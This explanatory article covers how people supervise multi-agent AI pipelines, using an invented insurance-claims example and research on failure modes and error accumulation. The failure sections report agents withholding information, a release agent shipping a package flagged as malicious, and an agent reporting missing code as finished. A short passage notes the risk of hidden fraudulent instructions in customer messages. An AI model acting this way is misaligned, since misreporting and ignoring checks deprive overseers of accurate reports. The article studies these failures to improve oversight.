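# Supervising Teams of AI Agents: How People Design, Monitor and Correct Multi-Agent Workflows

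## What a supervisor of AI agents does

An AI agent is a language model that plans and carries out steps towards a goal, using tools such as files, databases or a web browser. Companies now often split a large task among several agents with different roles, which pass the work from one to the next in a pipeline. The pipeline's supervisor is the person who sets the agents' tasks and limits, decides which work to review, steps in when a run goes wrong and is responsible for the output. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of this general kind for AI systems it classes as high-risk.

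### Agents, pipelines and handoffs

A chatbot gives one answer to one question, and a person normally reads the answer before it has any effect. An agent works toward a goal over several steps. It may search a database, open a file, send a message, and try another approach when a step fails. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) similarly defines an agent as software that plans and acts by itself with tools, and excludes AI that only completes lines of code.

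Agents in a pipeline usually pass their work to other agents. A handoff is the point where one agent passes a task, a result or information to another. An orchestrator, which may be an agent or an ordinary program, assigns the tasks and collects the results. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes pipelines with separate roles for planning, executing and evaluating, and warns that exchanges between these roles can obscure important information before a person sees any output. To find out what happened in a run, a supervisor reads the trace, which records messages between agents, tool calls, results and any visible reasoning. Supervisors need the trace but cannot rely on it completely, because the reasoning an agent writes out does not always reflect what drove its actions.

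Companies have run ordinary business software unattended for decades. A programmer fixed its rules in advance, so the same input generally gives the same output, and an input that fits no rule tends to stop the program with an error. When no rule fits, an agent will usually find some way to continue, which is why people use agents and also why nobody can list beforehand everything an agent might do. Mitchell and colleagues infer that testing before release cannot cover every problem and that people have to assess some of an agent's actions while it runs.

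An invented example makes the job easier to picture. An insurer handles 400 household claims a day with five agents under one supervisor. (All figures for this insurer are illustrative.) An ordinary program acts as orchestrator and starts the agents in this order:

| Agent | What it does | What it hands on |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Reads the customer's message and photographs | A claim record with policy number, date, cause and damaged items |
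| Policy check | Compares the record with the insurance contract | A decision on cover, and the deductible (the part of the loss that the customer bears) |
| Damage estimate | Prices the repair from photographs and quotes | A sum of money |
| Payment | Subtracts the deductible and transfers the rest | A confirmation |
| Customer letter | Explains the outcome | A letter to the customer |

Suppose a customer writes on 9 March about a pipe that burst on 27 February, before their policy began on 1 March, and the intake agent records 9 March as the date of the damage. The policy-check agent finds that the policy was in force on the recorded date, and the remaining steps produce a sensible estimate, a payment and a courteous letter. Every later step is correct given its input. If a claims handler had asked a chatbot to summarise the same message, the handler might well have caught the wrong date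 because a person was reading.

The supervisor cannot restore that safeguard by reading everything. Five agents working on 400 claims a day produce 2,000 pieces of work and 1,600 handoffs. An eight-hour day allows 72 seconds for each claim, or about 14 for each agent's contribution, with no breaks and no time to fix anything. So the supervisor has to choose what to check, and much of the skill is in making that choice well.

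### What agents can finish by late 2026

One person can reasonably supervise 400 claims only if the agents get most ordinary work right. There is good evidence that agents now finish a great deal of work unaided, though that evidence comes mostly from AI research and software, not from insurance. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August 2026. This figure counts running time. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, presented it as research output, which is a much stronger claim because an agent can run all day and produce nothing anyone keeps.

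Completion rates are more informative, and they vary widely by task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported figures that OpenAI released in November. Agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, the long computations that produce a model, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. A supervisor who knew only the average would trust the agents too little with training-run checks and far too much with complex inference code.

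Part of the explanation may be how easily anyone can verify the result. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, updated its measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the models continued to improve exponentially in some respects but remained weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR had models design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. Training works best where a program can mark the answer right or wrong, and much office work can't be marked that way. In the insurer's pipeline, a program can check the total of a repair bill, but not a decision about whether an unusual loss falls under a vaguely worded clause.

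Work inside companies also looks harder than benchmarks suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the length of task that agents complete with 80% success, measured by how long a person would need. Estimates from benchmark scores were 33 times the length OpenAI measured internally and 41 times Google's figure. Some of this gap may come from messier tasks more than from weaker agents, but supervisors also deal with messy tasks.

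At OpenAI, a growing number of researchers run four or more agents at once. Agents write code, troubleshoot and monitor experiments, but very little of their output is high-level planning. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

### Supervisory control

Engineers described this kind of job long before language models existed. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) examined how people could direct remote undersea vehicles, including semiautonomous ones that do part of the work themselves. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, later chaired a workshop on the subject for the US National Research Council. The workshop's report, *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), defined supervisory control as the human activity of "initiating, monitoring,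 and adjusting processes" that otherwise run automatically. The term is based on an analogy with an office, with the computer in place of the staff who turn a manager's general directions into detailed actions and report back in summary form.

Even a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and holds the doors open is doing a little of this. In larger systems, Sheridan and Hennessy found the same cycle of five activities, and it fits the insurer closely:

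- **Plan:** the supervisor decides which claims the agents may settle and up to what sum.
- **Instruct:** the supervisor turns those decisions into instructions and settings.
- **Monitor:** the supervisor follows the run and makes small adjustments.
- **Intervene:** the supervisor halts payments, say, when the estimates start to look wrong.
- **Learn:** the supervisor uses what happened to plan the next run better.

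The small adjustments happen within moments. An intervention leads back to new instructions more slowly, and lessons take longest to reach the plan.

Sheridan and Hennessy acknowledged that a supervisor of a complex system cannot follow every event in it, and could not weigh every relevant factor even with all the information. They wanted systems to show only what a decision requires and to draw attention to failures. They also noticed that operators act on how trustworthy a system seems, regardless of its actual record. An operator with too little trust spends their time checking low-level functions and may end up doing the task by hand. Operators can also trust a system too much. Sheridan and Hennessy cite a study in which relative novices handed a task to a computer despite readily available evidence that they could do it better and faster themselves.

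The cycle applies well enough to agents, but the analogy is weaker for monitoring. Sheridan and his colleagues had power stations, ships and aircraft in mind, where a temperature or a heading has a target value and an instrument shows the deviation. No instrument shows that a damage estimate is several hundred euros too high, so the supervisor has to read the agents' work and judge it, which is slower than watching a dial and easier to do badly.

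### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained why watching dials was already hard, drawing mainly on process plants such as chemical works and partly on flight decks. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These may be an arbitrary collection, and often nobody has thought much about how to support the person doing them.

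Those tasks typically include taking over in an emergency. By then something has gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual, but automation has removed the daily practice that maintains it. The operator's knowledge also declines, because people recall quickly what they use often and come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing what follows. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the experience of people who had once run them by hand, which the next generation of operators would not have. The operator also needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for this, but someone who has to act at once on an alarm has no time to do so.

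An operator cannot reliably monitor a system just by watching it. Bainbridge pointed to vigilance experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot attend effectively for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An automatic alarm can take over the watching, but then someone must notice when the alarm itself fails. Making operators keep a written log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

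Bainbridge's deepest objection is that the company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. When the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the operator cannot verify each decision in real time and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called the resulting job "very boring but very responsible". The last irony she describes is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

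Bainbridge ran no new experiment, and parts of her argument, such as the fine timing of manual adjustments, have no counterpart in claims handling. The parts about knowledge and attention apply fairly easily. The agents process the insurer's ordinary claims without the supervisor, who gets the ones they couldn't resolve, perhaps a house with two overlapping policies or a commercial workshop in a garage. A former claims handler can compare such a case with years of ordinary ones, but a successor who has only ever supervised the pipeline lacks that experience. Mitchell and colleagues argue that Bainbridge's irony already applies to AI agents, though they describe the evidence as still emerging.

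### How developers oversee agents in practice

Sheridan's account of what supervisors should do and Bainbridge's account of why they might fail both predate language-model agents. In July and August 2025, Dhanorkar and colleagues, three researchers at Microsoft, interviewed 17 developers who use these agents. Each interview lasted about an hour. All the developers used agents at least weekly, 12 used them daily, and 13 had seven or more years of programming experience. The researchers labelled recurring practices in the transcripts and grouped the labels into broader themes over three rounds.

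Researchers found at least four forms of oversight work. One is setting up controls before assigning any task. Developers adjusted how freely an agent could act, listed things it must never delete, and wrote standing instructions about the project. One developer called the instruction file the most important asset. Others kept the default settings, and several felt they had little control over what the agent did.

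Supervisors also plan together with the agent. Developers drafted a plan with it, questioned its choices and cut the work into small pieces that they could test separately. Sometimes they wrote the crucial lines of code themselves to show what they meant. One developer had learned from experience not to leave an agent alone, because it would make an important technical decision in one part of a project and, hours later, a conflicting one elsewhere. It was difficult to know how much to spell out, because what is obvious to a colleague may be missing from an agent's instructions.

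The developers rarely monitored agents live. Most never set out to read an agent's reasoning as it worked, and those who looked mostly skimmed it. They relied instead on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. Correcting an agent midway often failed, and one developer preferred to stop the agent, rewrite the request and start again.

The developers said the most about reviewing code after the agent had written it. One read and approved every line of code that had to fit into a larger system, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a quick prototype. Reviewing was laborious because they understood the code less well than if they had written it themselves. Each correction might also have changed something elsewhere, so they had to review it all again.

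These four forms overlap with Sheridan's 1984 cycle, but developers put their effort into the start and end of a run and did little in between. Sheridan's cycle has no separate step for reviewing a finished product, presumably because running a power station doesn't produce a finished document to review.

The developers had more output than they could read, so they settled for what Dhanorkar and colleagues call efficient, not perfect, oversight. They treated a good plan as evidence that the agent had followed it, took passing tests as proof of correct code, and skimmed summaries for anything odd. They also tended to trust the agent in areas they did not know well. One shipped a feature in Go, a programming language that the developer had not known a month before. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. The insurer's supervisor, with 72 seconds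 for each claim, would need some too. Relying on tests makes sense if a person has made sure that the tests capture what the customer wants, a condition that one developer stated explicitly. Trusting the agent more in unfamiliar areas is less sound, because developers then check less where they are already least able to spot mistakes. The study does not show how many errors either shortcut let through, because it recorded what people said about their work and did not measure the results.

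There are other reasons for caution. Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at the same company as the researchers, partly because confidentiality agreements made developers elsewhere reluctant to talk, although the five outsiders described similar experiences. Most had generous budgets and hardly needed to consider what an agent cost to run. The interviewers asked what people did before, during and after a run, and the researchers acknowledge that these questions partly shaped how they divided the work into different forms.

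Task size matters most for anyone who runs a pipeline. On production software, these developers usually delegated small jobs that an agent might finish in a minute or less, and Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that this is why so few watched. Longer tasks may need closer attention. In OpenAI's September figures, which cover the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. That proportion is approximate because an AI classifier labeled the outcomes and the count excludes unclear cases.

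## How pipelines of agents fail

In the burst-pipe claim, the intake agent recorded the wrong date and four other agents worked correctly from it. Pipelines also fail in many other ways, and a supervisor who knows the common ones can look for them in a trace. Several later studies use the catalogue of failures that Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) published in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*

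### Fourteen kinds of failure

The researchers, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, studied open-source frameworks for building teams of agents. Six experts read 150 traces from five frameworks. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines each. The experts started without a list of categories, wrote down whatever went wrong, and stopped when they found no new kinds of failure in further traces.

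To test whether different people would apply the categories in the same way, three experts separately labelled the same five traces, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. They repeated this twice with other traces. Agreement in the final rounds reached 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

OpenAI's o1 model then labelled 1,642 traces from seven frameworks. In a comparison with the human experts, its agreement score was 0.77. It found 77% of the failures the experts had marked, and they had marked about 83% of the failures it reported. Small differences between percentages based on o1's labels therefore mean little.

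The percentages add up to 100, so they are shares of all the failures that o1 labelled, not the proportion of runs with each kind of failure. One run could contain several failures.

| Group | Failure | Share | What it might look like at the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | Repeating finished steps | 15.7% | The damage agent prices the same kitchen floor four times |
| | Not noticing that the task is done | 12.4% | The letter agent keeps redrafting a letter that was ready to send |
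| | Ignoring the task's requirements | 11.8% | The damage agent prices an oak floor when the policy pays only for a like-for-like repair |
| | Losing earlier conversation | 2.8% | The intake agent forgets that the customer has corrected the address |
| | Stepping outside its role | 1.5% | The intake agent promises the customer that the policy covers the loss |
| Misalignment | Reasoning and action that do not match | 13.2% | The payment agent works out €1,200 and transfers €1,500 |
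| | Drifting off the task | 7.4% | The damage agent starts investigating which plumber caused the leak |
| | Assuming instead of asking | 6.8% | The intake agent takes the date of the message as the date of the damage |
| | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% | The policy-check agent starts again halfway through a claim |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% | The payment agent overlooks the deductible that the policy-check agent reported |
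| | Withholding information | 0.85% | The intake agent sees that a photograph is three years old and does not pass this on |
| Verification | Checking incorrectly | 9.1% | A verifier compares the bank details with another customer's file |
| | Checking too little or not at all | 8.2% | A verifier confirms that the record contains a date, but not that it is the right one |
| | Stopping too early | 6.2% | The pipeline closes the claim before the second repair quote arrives |

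Cemri and colleagues attribute the first group of failures largely to the way people set up a system. Their example is ChatDev, a framework whose agents play the staff of a software company. A user asked it for a version of the word game Wordle with a new word each day, and it wrote a program with a fixed list of words. It did the same when a more explicit request ruled out a fixed list. The model may have contributed to the failure, but two changes to ChatDev's design raised its success rate with the same model.

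In one example of misalignment, an agent that handled a phone service had information about the required username format but did not pass it to the orchestrator. The orchestrator did not request it, and its logins kept failing. The most common failure in this group, a mismatch between reasoning and action, fits slightly awkwardly because an agent working alone can also plan one thing and do another.

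ChatDev wrote a chess program that compiled and passed review without being tested against the rules of chess, and it was unusable. Many of the verifiers in these frameworks made only superficial checks, even when instructed to be thorough. Verification failures are the smallest of the three groups, but good checks would also have caught many of the failures in the other two.

### What newer models changed

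These frameworks failed on between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks, depending on the framework and the test. They ran mainly on GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which AI companies have long since replaced, so the rates are out of date, but the failure categories have held up better.

*IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) applied these failure categories to 310 traces of an agent diagnosing faults in computer systems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest of the three models tested, never lost the earlier conversation. GPT-OSS-120B, a weaker model from OpenAI, lost it in 24% of traces. Its actions did not match its reasoning in 94% of traces, compared with 31% for Gemini. These results suggest that both failures become less common as models improve. They are indirect evidence of how teams have changed since 2025, because the agent worked alone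 and all three models were in use at the same time.

Broken tools also cause less trouble than they used to. *OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) simulated a tool failure during a chain of calculations, and three recent Claude models recovered every time by doing the arithmetic themselves.

Repetition was the most common failure in the 2025 data, but it is not a reliable sign that a run is going wrong. In the IBM and Berkeley traces, one model repeated steps in more than 90% of its successful runs. An engineer who has just restarted a server will also run the same query several times to check that the fix is holding. At the insurer, it may be sensible for an agent to look at a blurred photograph twice, but not to send a second transfer to the same customer.

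Poor checking has remained a problem. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) compared failed and successful runs from the same three models and found that incorrect verification showed the largest difference in frequency between failures and successes. It appeared in 66% of Gemini's failed runs and 14% of its successful ones. Part of that difference is expected, because a run that ends with a wrong answer has usually passed a bad check or had none.

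*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, October 2026) provides more direct evidence. It examined more than 2,500 runs with models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, and found no case in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. Agents sometimes redid a calculation, but they accepted statements about files, websites and records without checking them. One agent accepted another agent's quotations from four news outlets and reported that there were no contradictions, without opening any of the four sources.

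The agent in charge often submitted its work before the other agents had replied. In one legal task, it wrote that nobody had provided an expert report, although an agent it had never contacted had the file. In a software release, a security agent marked a package as malicious and told the release agent to block it, but the release agent shipped it anyway.

The agents in these runs worked for different people or organisations and could not see each other's files, so checking was harder than it would be inside one insurer. Shekkizhar and colleagues also relied partly on automatic labelling, which may have missed some checks, and they make no claim about how often each failure occurs. Even so, an insurer would be unwise to assume that its payment agent will question an odd-looking date.

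Agents also still act on assumptions without reading the data they are given. This was the most common failure in *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous agents, and accounted for 21.9% of the cases in which a model failed the same task in all three attempts. Results also varied between attempts. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 91.3% of general tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 75.2% all three times. A supervisor who tries a new kind of claim once and gets a good result therefore can't assume that the agents will handle such claims reliably.

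Coordination has improved, at least in software, but pairs of agents still often fail. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave two agents related features to add to the same program. Pairs running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25% of the time, about half the rate of a single agent that did both jobs. The researchers read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42% of them, an agent had heard its partner's plan but did not account for the partner's work. In another 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised, and in one of these runs it reported missing code as finished. In the remaining 26%, agents failed to share information or answer questions.

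By May, CooperBench (2026) reported different results. Loosely coordinated pairs passed 51% of tasks, single agents 56%, and teams with a lead agent and a shared task list 61%. The insurer's fixed order of steps is closer to the teams' structure than to the pairs' loose coordination.

Communication can still break down badly when each agent holds only part of the information. *Sanzaru* (Li, An and Du, 2026) set bomb-defusal puzzles for teams of three agents, in which one agent could not hear, one could not speak and one could not see. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 90% of the puzzles when one agent had all the information and controls, but 41% as a team. Across seven models, Li and colleagues attributed about 60% of the teams' losses to communication. They designed the puzzles to make communication hard, but an insurer could create a similar problem by accident if it gave a claim's photographs to one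 agent and the customer's explanation of them to another.

### How errors accumulate

The failures that have become less common tended to be easy to see, such as a tool error or an agent that had plainly lost track of its task. An unchecked assumption usually produces a claim that looks normal, so the supervisor needs to estimate how many faulty claims to expect, including those nobody has noticed.

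Suppose each of the insurer's five agents is right 97% of the time, where "right" means right given the input it received. The wrong date in the burst-pipe claim then counts as one mistake, made by the intake agent, even though it spoils everything that follows. Suppose also that the mistakes are independent, so that an error by one agent on a claim makes an error by another neither more nor less likely. The chance that a claim comes through clean is

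0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 = 0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86.

The other 14% of claims, about 56 of the day's 400, contain at least one mistake. A manager who tested each agent separately would see five scores of 97% and might reasonably approve them all.

The number of claims with mistakes depends heavily on both the accuracy of each step and the number of steps. At 99% accuracy per step, about 20 claims a day contain a mistake. To reduce that to four, each agent would have to be right 99.8% of the time. If the insurer instead divided the work among ten agents, each still right 97% of the time, about 105 claims a day would contain a mistake. Smaller steps may be easier to get right, so splitting the work can still reduce mistakes, but only if accuracy per step rises enough to make up for the extra steps.

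### Why real errors are not independent

In practice, agents in a pipeline tend to make mistakes on the same cases. An insurance claim with blurred photographs and a vaguely worded policy is difficult for several agents at once. Agents built on the same model may also misread the same sentence in the same way.

When agents tend to make mistakes on the same claims, the number of faulty claims can be smaller than the formula predicts. Suppose five agents each handle the same 400 claims a day and are each wrong 3% of the time. Together they make 60 mistakes a day. If the mistakes are independent, they affect about 56 claims. If all five agents always go wrong on the same claims, only 12 are faulty. The most that could be faulty is 60, if every mistake fell on a different claim, so 56 is close to the worst case for this error rate.

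The same clustering makes the errors harder to catch. Suppose the insurer adds a verifier that detects 90% of faulty claims. If its errors are independent of the other agents', about six of the 56 faulty claims get past it. But if half of the 56 come from a misreading that the verifier shares, and it misses all of those, about 31 get through even though it still catches 90% of the rest.

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, found some support for this worry in debates, where several agents discuss a question before settling on an answer. Teams built on one model had fewer communication failures than mixed teams, but they failed to correct mistakes more often. The researchers suggest that agents built on the same model share blind spots. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper,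 argues that large models agree with one another almost completely and correct very little, while small models stay more independent. If that holds for current models, moving every agent to the same stronger model would reduce mistakes but make the remaining ones harder for the other agents to catch.

Mistakes can also cluster in time. If errors were independent, the insurer would have about 43 to 70 faulty claims on most days. But one wrong line in the policy-check agent's instructions could spoil every water-damage claim on a single morning. A supervisor could not predict this from the long-run average, and one used to 56 faulty claims a day may be slow to believe it.

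The formula also assumes that a mistake stays in the claim, but a later step sometimes repairs it. Pitre and colleagues examined 500 debates that ended with the right answer and found at least one error in 91.2% of them. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35% in each, but failures to recover from an error appeared in 37% of the successful debates and 94% of the failed ones. The models were fairly small. A debate also offers more chances for repair than a pipeline does, because every agent sees the question and can return to it, whereas the insurer's letter agent may never see the photographs.

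Chen and colleagues tested recovery in a setting much closer to the insurer's. They recast their chain of calculations as a loan approval with four roles (intake officer, risk analyst, compliance officer and approval manager) and deliberately introduced faults. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the right final result in 70% of runs after a tool failure and in 40% after an ambiguous instruction. It never reached the right result after corrupted information, conflicting results or a premature action. Retrying did not help with those three faults because they were still there on the second attempt.

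In longer versions of the calculation, the same three faults spoiled every later stage. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly due to the design of the task, since each calculation needs the previous result. Some stages of the insurer's pipeline also depend on earlier ones. An agent given the wrong date, for example, cannot correctly decide on cover. But a mistake in the customer's letter comes too late to affect the payment.

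Agents can also spread a mistake even when their own task doesn't force them to repeat it. In *From Spark to Fire* (2026), researchers planted an error in the first agent's instructions, and in chain-shaped workflows the other agents adopted it one after another. The team's structure affects how far errors spread. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) estimated that errors in the trace grew 17.2-fold when agents worked separately and nobody checked their results before combining them, and 4.4-fold when an orchestrator checked the work. Both figures measure growth in trace errors, not in failed tasks, so they can't be multiplied by the insurer's 3%.

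Handoffs can introduce errors even when every agent does its job. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) damaged messages between agents and recorded whether anything signalled a problem at the time. Among the failed runs with complete records, 20.7% gave no immediate signal. The proportion was 76.2% when part of a message was missing, but zero when the final handoff of evidence did not arrive, because the next agent had nothing to work with and the run visibly failed.

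An empty claim record is therefore safer for the insurer than one that has lost only the customer's sentence about 27 February, because the second still looks complete and the policy-check agent will process it. The 76.2% figure needs some care because Zhou and colleagues counted some runs with correct answers as failures when the supporting evidence was missing.

In one comparison, a plain chain of agents completed 3.3% of tasks after a fault, while a version that also sent the original evidence directly to the final agent completed 53%. The comparison favored the second route, because five of the six kinds of fault affected the handoff that it bypassed. When the request for work was lost before any evidence existed, the second route made almost no difference. Still, on the same damaged runs, adding the route rescued between 19.3% and 27% of failures, while switching to a different model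 rescued at most 4.5%.

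## Planning the work: tasks, roles and handoffs

A supervisor can prevent some of these failures before any agent starts. In roughly this order, the supervisor decides whether the task needs several agents, divides it where the parts depend on each other least, gives each agent a role with limits and a definition of "done", writes down what each handoff must contain, chooses a verifier, and approves the finished plan. Early decisions constrain later ones. If one agent should have done the task alone, for example, a careful handoff can't help much.

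### One agent or several

Kim and colleagues tested up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on each of six benchmarks. Every model worked alone and in four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents never communicate, and a final step joins their answers. A centralised team has an orchestrator that assigns and reviews the work. In a decentralised team, the agents debate until they agree. A hybrid team has an orchestrator but also lets the agents message one another. Teams and single agents had the same tools, instructions and limit on total steps.

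| Kind of task | Single agent's success | Best reported team | Worst reported team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralised) |
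| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

The changes are relative to the single agent's score, so the best finance teams scored 63.1%, compared with 34.9% for the single agent. Across all six benchmarks, the average change was −0.3%. Teams failed tasks at about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's rate, a much smaller increase than the 17.2-fold growth in trace errors.

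The traces help explain the spread. A question about a merger splits naturally into regulation and news, company filings, and the effect on operations, so three agents can research these at the same time and an orchestrator can combine their findings. A single agent built a wall in Minecraft by looking up the recipe, placing the blocks and crafting it. A team gave the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, although only the crafting needed doing, and used much of its budget on messages.

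Kim and colleagues estimate that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds at about 45% of a kind of task, because there is less left to gain while the coordination overhead stays the same. The table fits this only loosely. Command-line work is below that threshold, yet centralised teams did much worse at it than single agents, and decentralised teams gained slightly on office tasks, which are well above it. Teams with a lead agent also beat single agents above the threshold in the newer CooperBench results, although those tasks are already split into two separate features. The statistical model behind the estimate explains only about 37% of the variation in scores on cases it wasn't fitted to. It is better at ranking the options, and picked the best arrangement in 87% of those cases, against 20% for a random guess.

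Teams also cost more than single agents because they use more tokens, the short fragments of words by which AI companies measure and bill text. Kim and colleagues found that teams needed between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent for the same performance. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* reports that in a commercial product, single agents used about four times as many tokens as a chat and teams about 15 times as many, so a team used nearly four times as many as a single agent.

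In Anthropic's system, a lead agent running on Claude Opus 4 sent several Claude Sonnet 4 agents to search in parallel. This team also outperformed a single agent, beating Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on the company's internal research test. When asked to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the team divided up the search and found the answers, while the single agent searched one step at a time and failed.

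Some of that advantage may come from using more tokens. On a hard web-search benchmark, Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in scores. Kim and colleagues, who capped the total steps, found that web-research teams gained at most 9.2%. The tests and models also differed, so budget may not explain the whole gap between the two teams' results. An easy test before building a team is to give one agent the team's budget and see how well it does.

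Adding agents to an existing team raises the same problem. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a study of software teams, lists redundant output, limited diversity and growing coordination overhead among earlier researchers' explanations for the limits of larger teams.

Splitting work among agents can also save time. Anthropic cut research time on complex questions by up to 90% by running searches in parallel. The insurer can get much of that speed without splitting any claim. Its 400 claims don't depend on each other, so 20 copies of one agent could each work on a different one. Within a claim, most steps depend on the step before, and work of that kind suited teams worst in Minecraft.

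The insurer may still have good reasons to divide a claim among agents. An agent that both reads customers' messages and moves money might follow a fraudulent instruction hidden in a message. A separate payment agent never has to process the message. Benchmarks of task success don't measure this protection, so the insurer has to weigh it against the extra cost and handoffs.

### Dividing the task

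At every handoff, an agent compresses the information it has into a message. Kim and colleagues regard the resulting loss of detail as unavoidable when agents work together, so it is best to divide a task where little information has to pass between agents. *Rethinking Software Engineering for Agentic AI Systems* (Alenezi, 2026), a review of 23 studies, reports that language models perform much worse on pieces of software that depend on one another. Anthropic likewise advises against using teams for work in which all the agents need the same context.

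The supervisor can find the dependencies by listing what each step needs and produces. At the insurer, the policy check needs the contract and the date and cause of the damage. The damage estimate needs the photographs and quotes but not the decision on cover. The policy check and the estimate could therefore run at the same time after intake, but payment needs both results.

Running the policy check and the estimate in parallel saves time but can waste work. Suppose intake takes one minute, the policy check two, the estimate four, and payment and the letter one each. The steps take nine minutes in sequence, or seven (1 + 4 + 1 + 1) with the policy check and the estimate in parallel. But if 40 of the day's 400 claims turn out not to be covered, the damage agent will have priced 40 repairs unnecessarily. Customers are unlikely to notice a two-minute difference, so the insurer should probably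 keep the steps in sequence.

The same list shows which steps need a language model. Subtracting a deductible doesn't need one, because an ordinary program will do it correctly every time. If payment involved nothing else, replacing the payment agent with a program would leave four steps that are each right 97% of the time, and the number of faulty claims would fall from about 56 a day to about 46. The insurer in this example uses a program for the subtraction but keeps a payment agent because some contracts divide the money between a homeowner and a mortgage lender, and the wording varies.

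### Which pieces to delegate

OpenAI's success rates were 79% for checking training runs and 25% for writing inference code, a gap wide enough to justify delegating the first task but not the second.

Suppose a job takes a person three hours. Briefing an agent and checking its work takes 45 minutes whether or not the agent succeeds, and after a failure the person does the whole job by hand. If the agent succeeds with probability *p*, the expected time in hours is

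0.75 + (1 − *p*) × 3.

At a 79% success rate, that comes to about 1.4 hours, less than half the time the job would take by hand. At 25% it comes to three hours, so the agent saves no time. The break-even success rate is the time spent on briefing and checking divided by the time the job takes by hand. If briefing and checking took 90 minutes instead of 45, the agent would have to succeed half the time, and OpenAI's 46% average for tasks of two to four hours would be too low.

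This calculation assumes the person catches every failure. A missed failure can set the work back by far more than three hours, so a supervisor should want a wider margin where mistakes are hard to spot.

Task length also matters. In October, agents completed 35% of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The rate for two-to-four-hour tasks doubled from 23%. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents over those months. Better models and better choices about what to delegate could both have contributed to the rise, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

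These success rates come from tasks that experienced researchers chose to delegate, presumably because they expected agents to do reasonably well. A supervisor who extends a pipeline to a kind of work that nobody has yet delegated should expect a lower rate until there are results to check. The insurer would benefit from recording success separately for burst pipes, storm damage and theft, because a single average could hide a kind of claim that its staff would handle faster themselves.

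### Roles, limits and a definition of "done"

Anthropic at first let its lead agent give short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One agent investigated the 2021 car chip shortage, while two others both looked into 2025 supply chains. The company concluded that each agent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries.

Agents also judge poorly how much effort a task needs. Early versions of Anthropic's system created as many as 50 agents for a simple question, so the company wrote limits into the lead agent's instructions. Finding a simple fact required one agent and three to ten tool calls, while a direct comparison might need two to four agents with 10 to 15 calls each. Alenezi cites an evaluation in which models with identical success rates differed 53-fold in cost, with one making 917 tool calls and another making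 three. Without a limit, a supervisor who checks only whether the work succeeded would miss this difference.

A specification for the insurer's damage-estimate agent might look like this:

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Task | Price the repair of every damaged item in the claim record |
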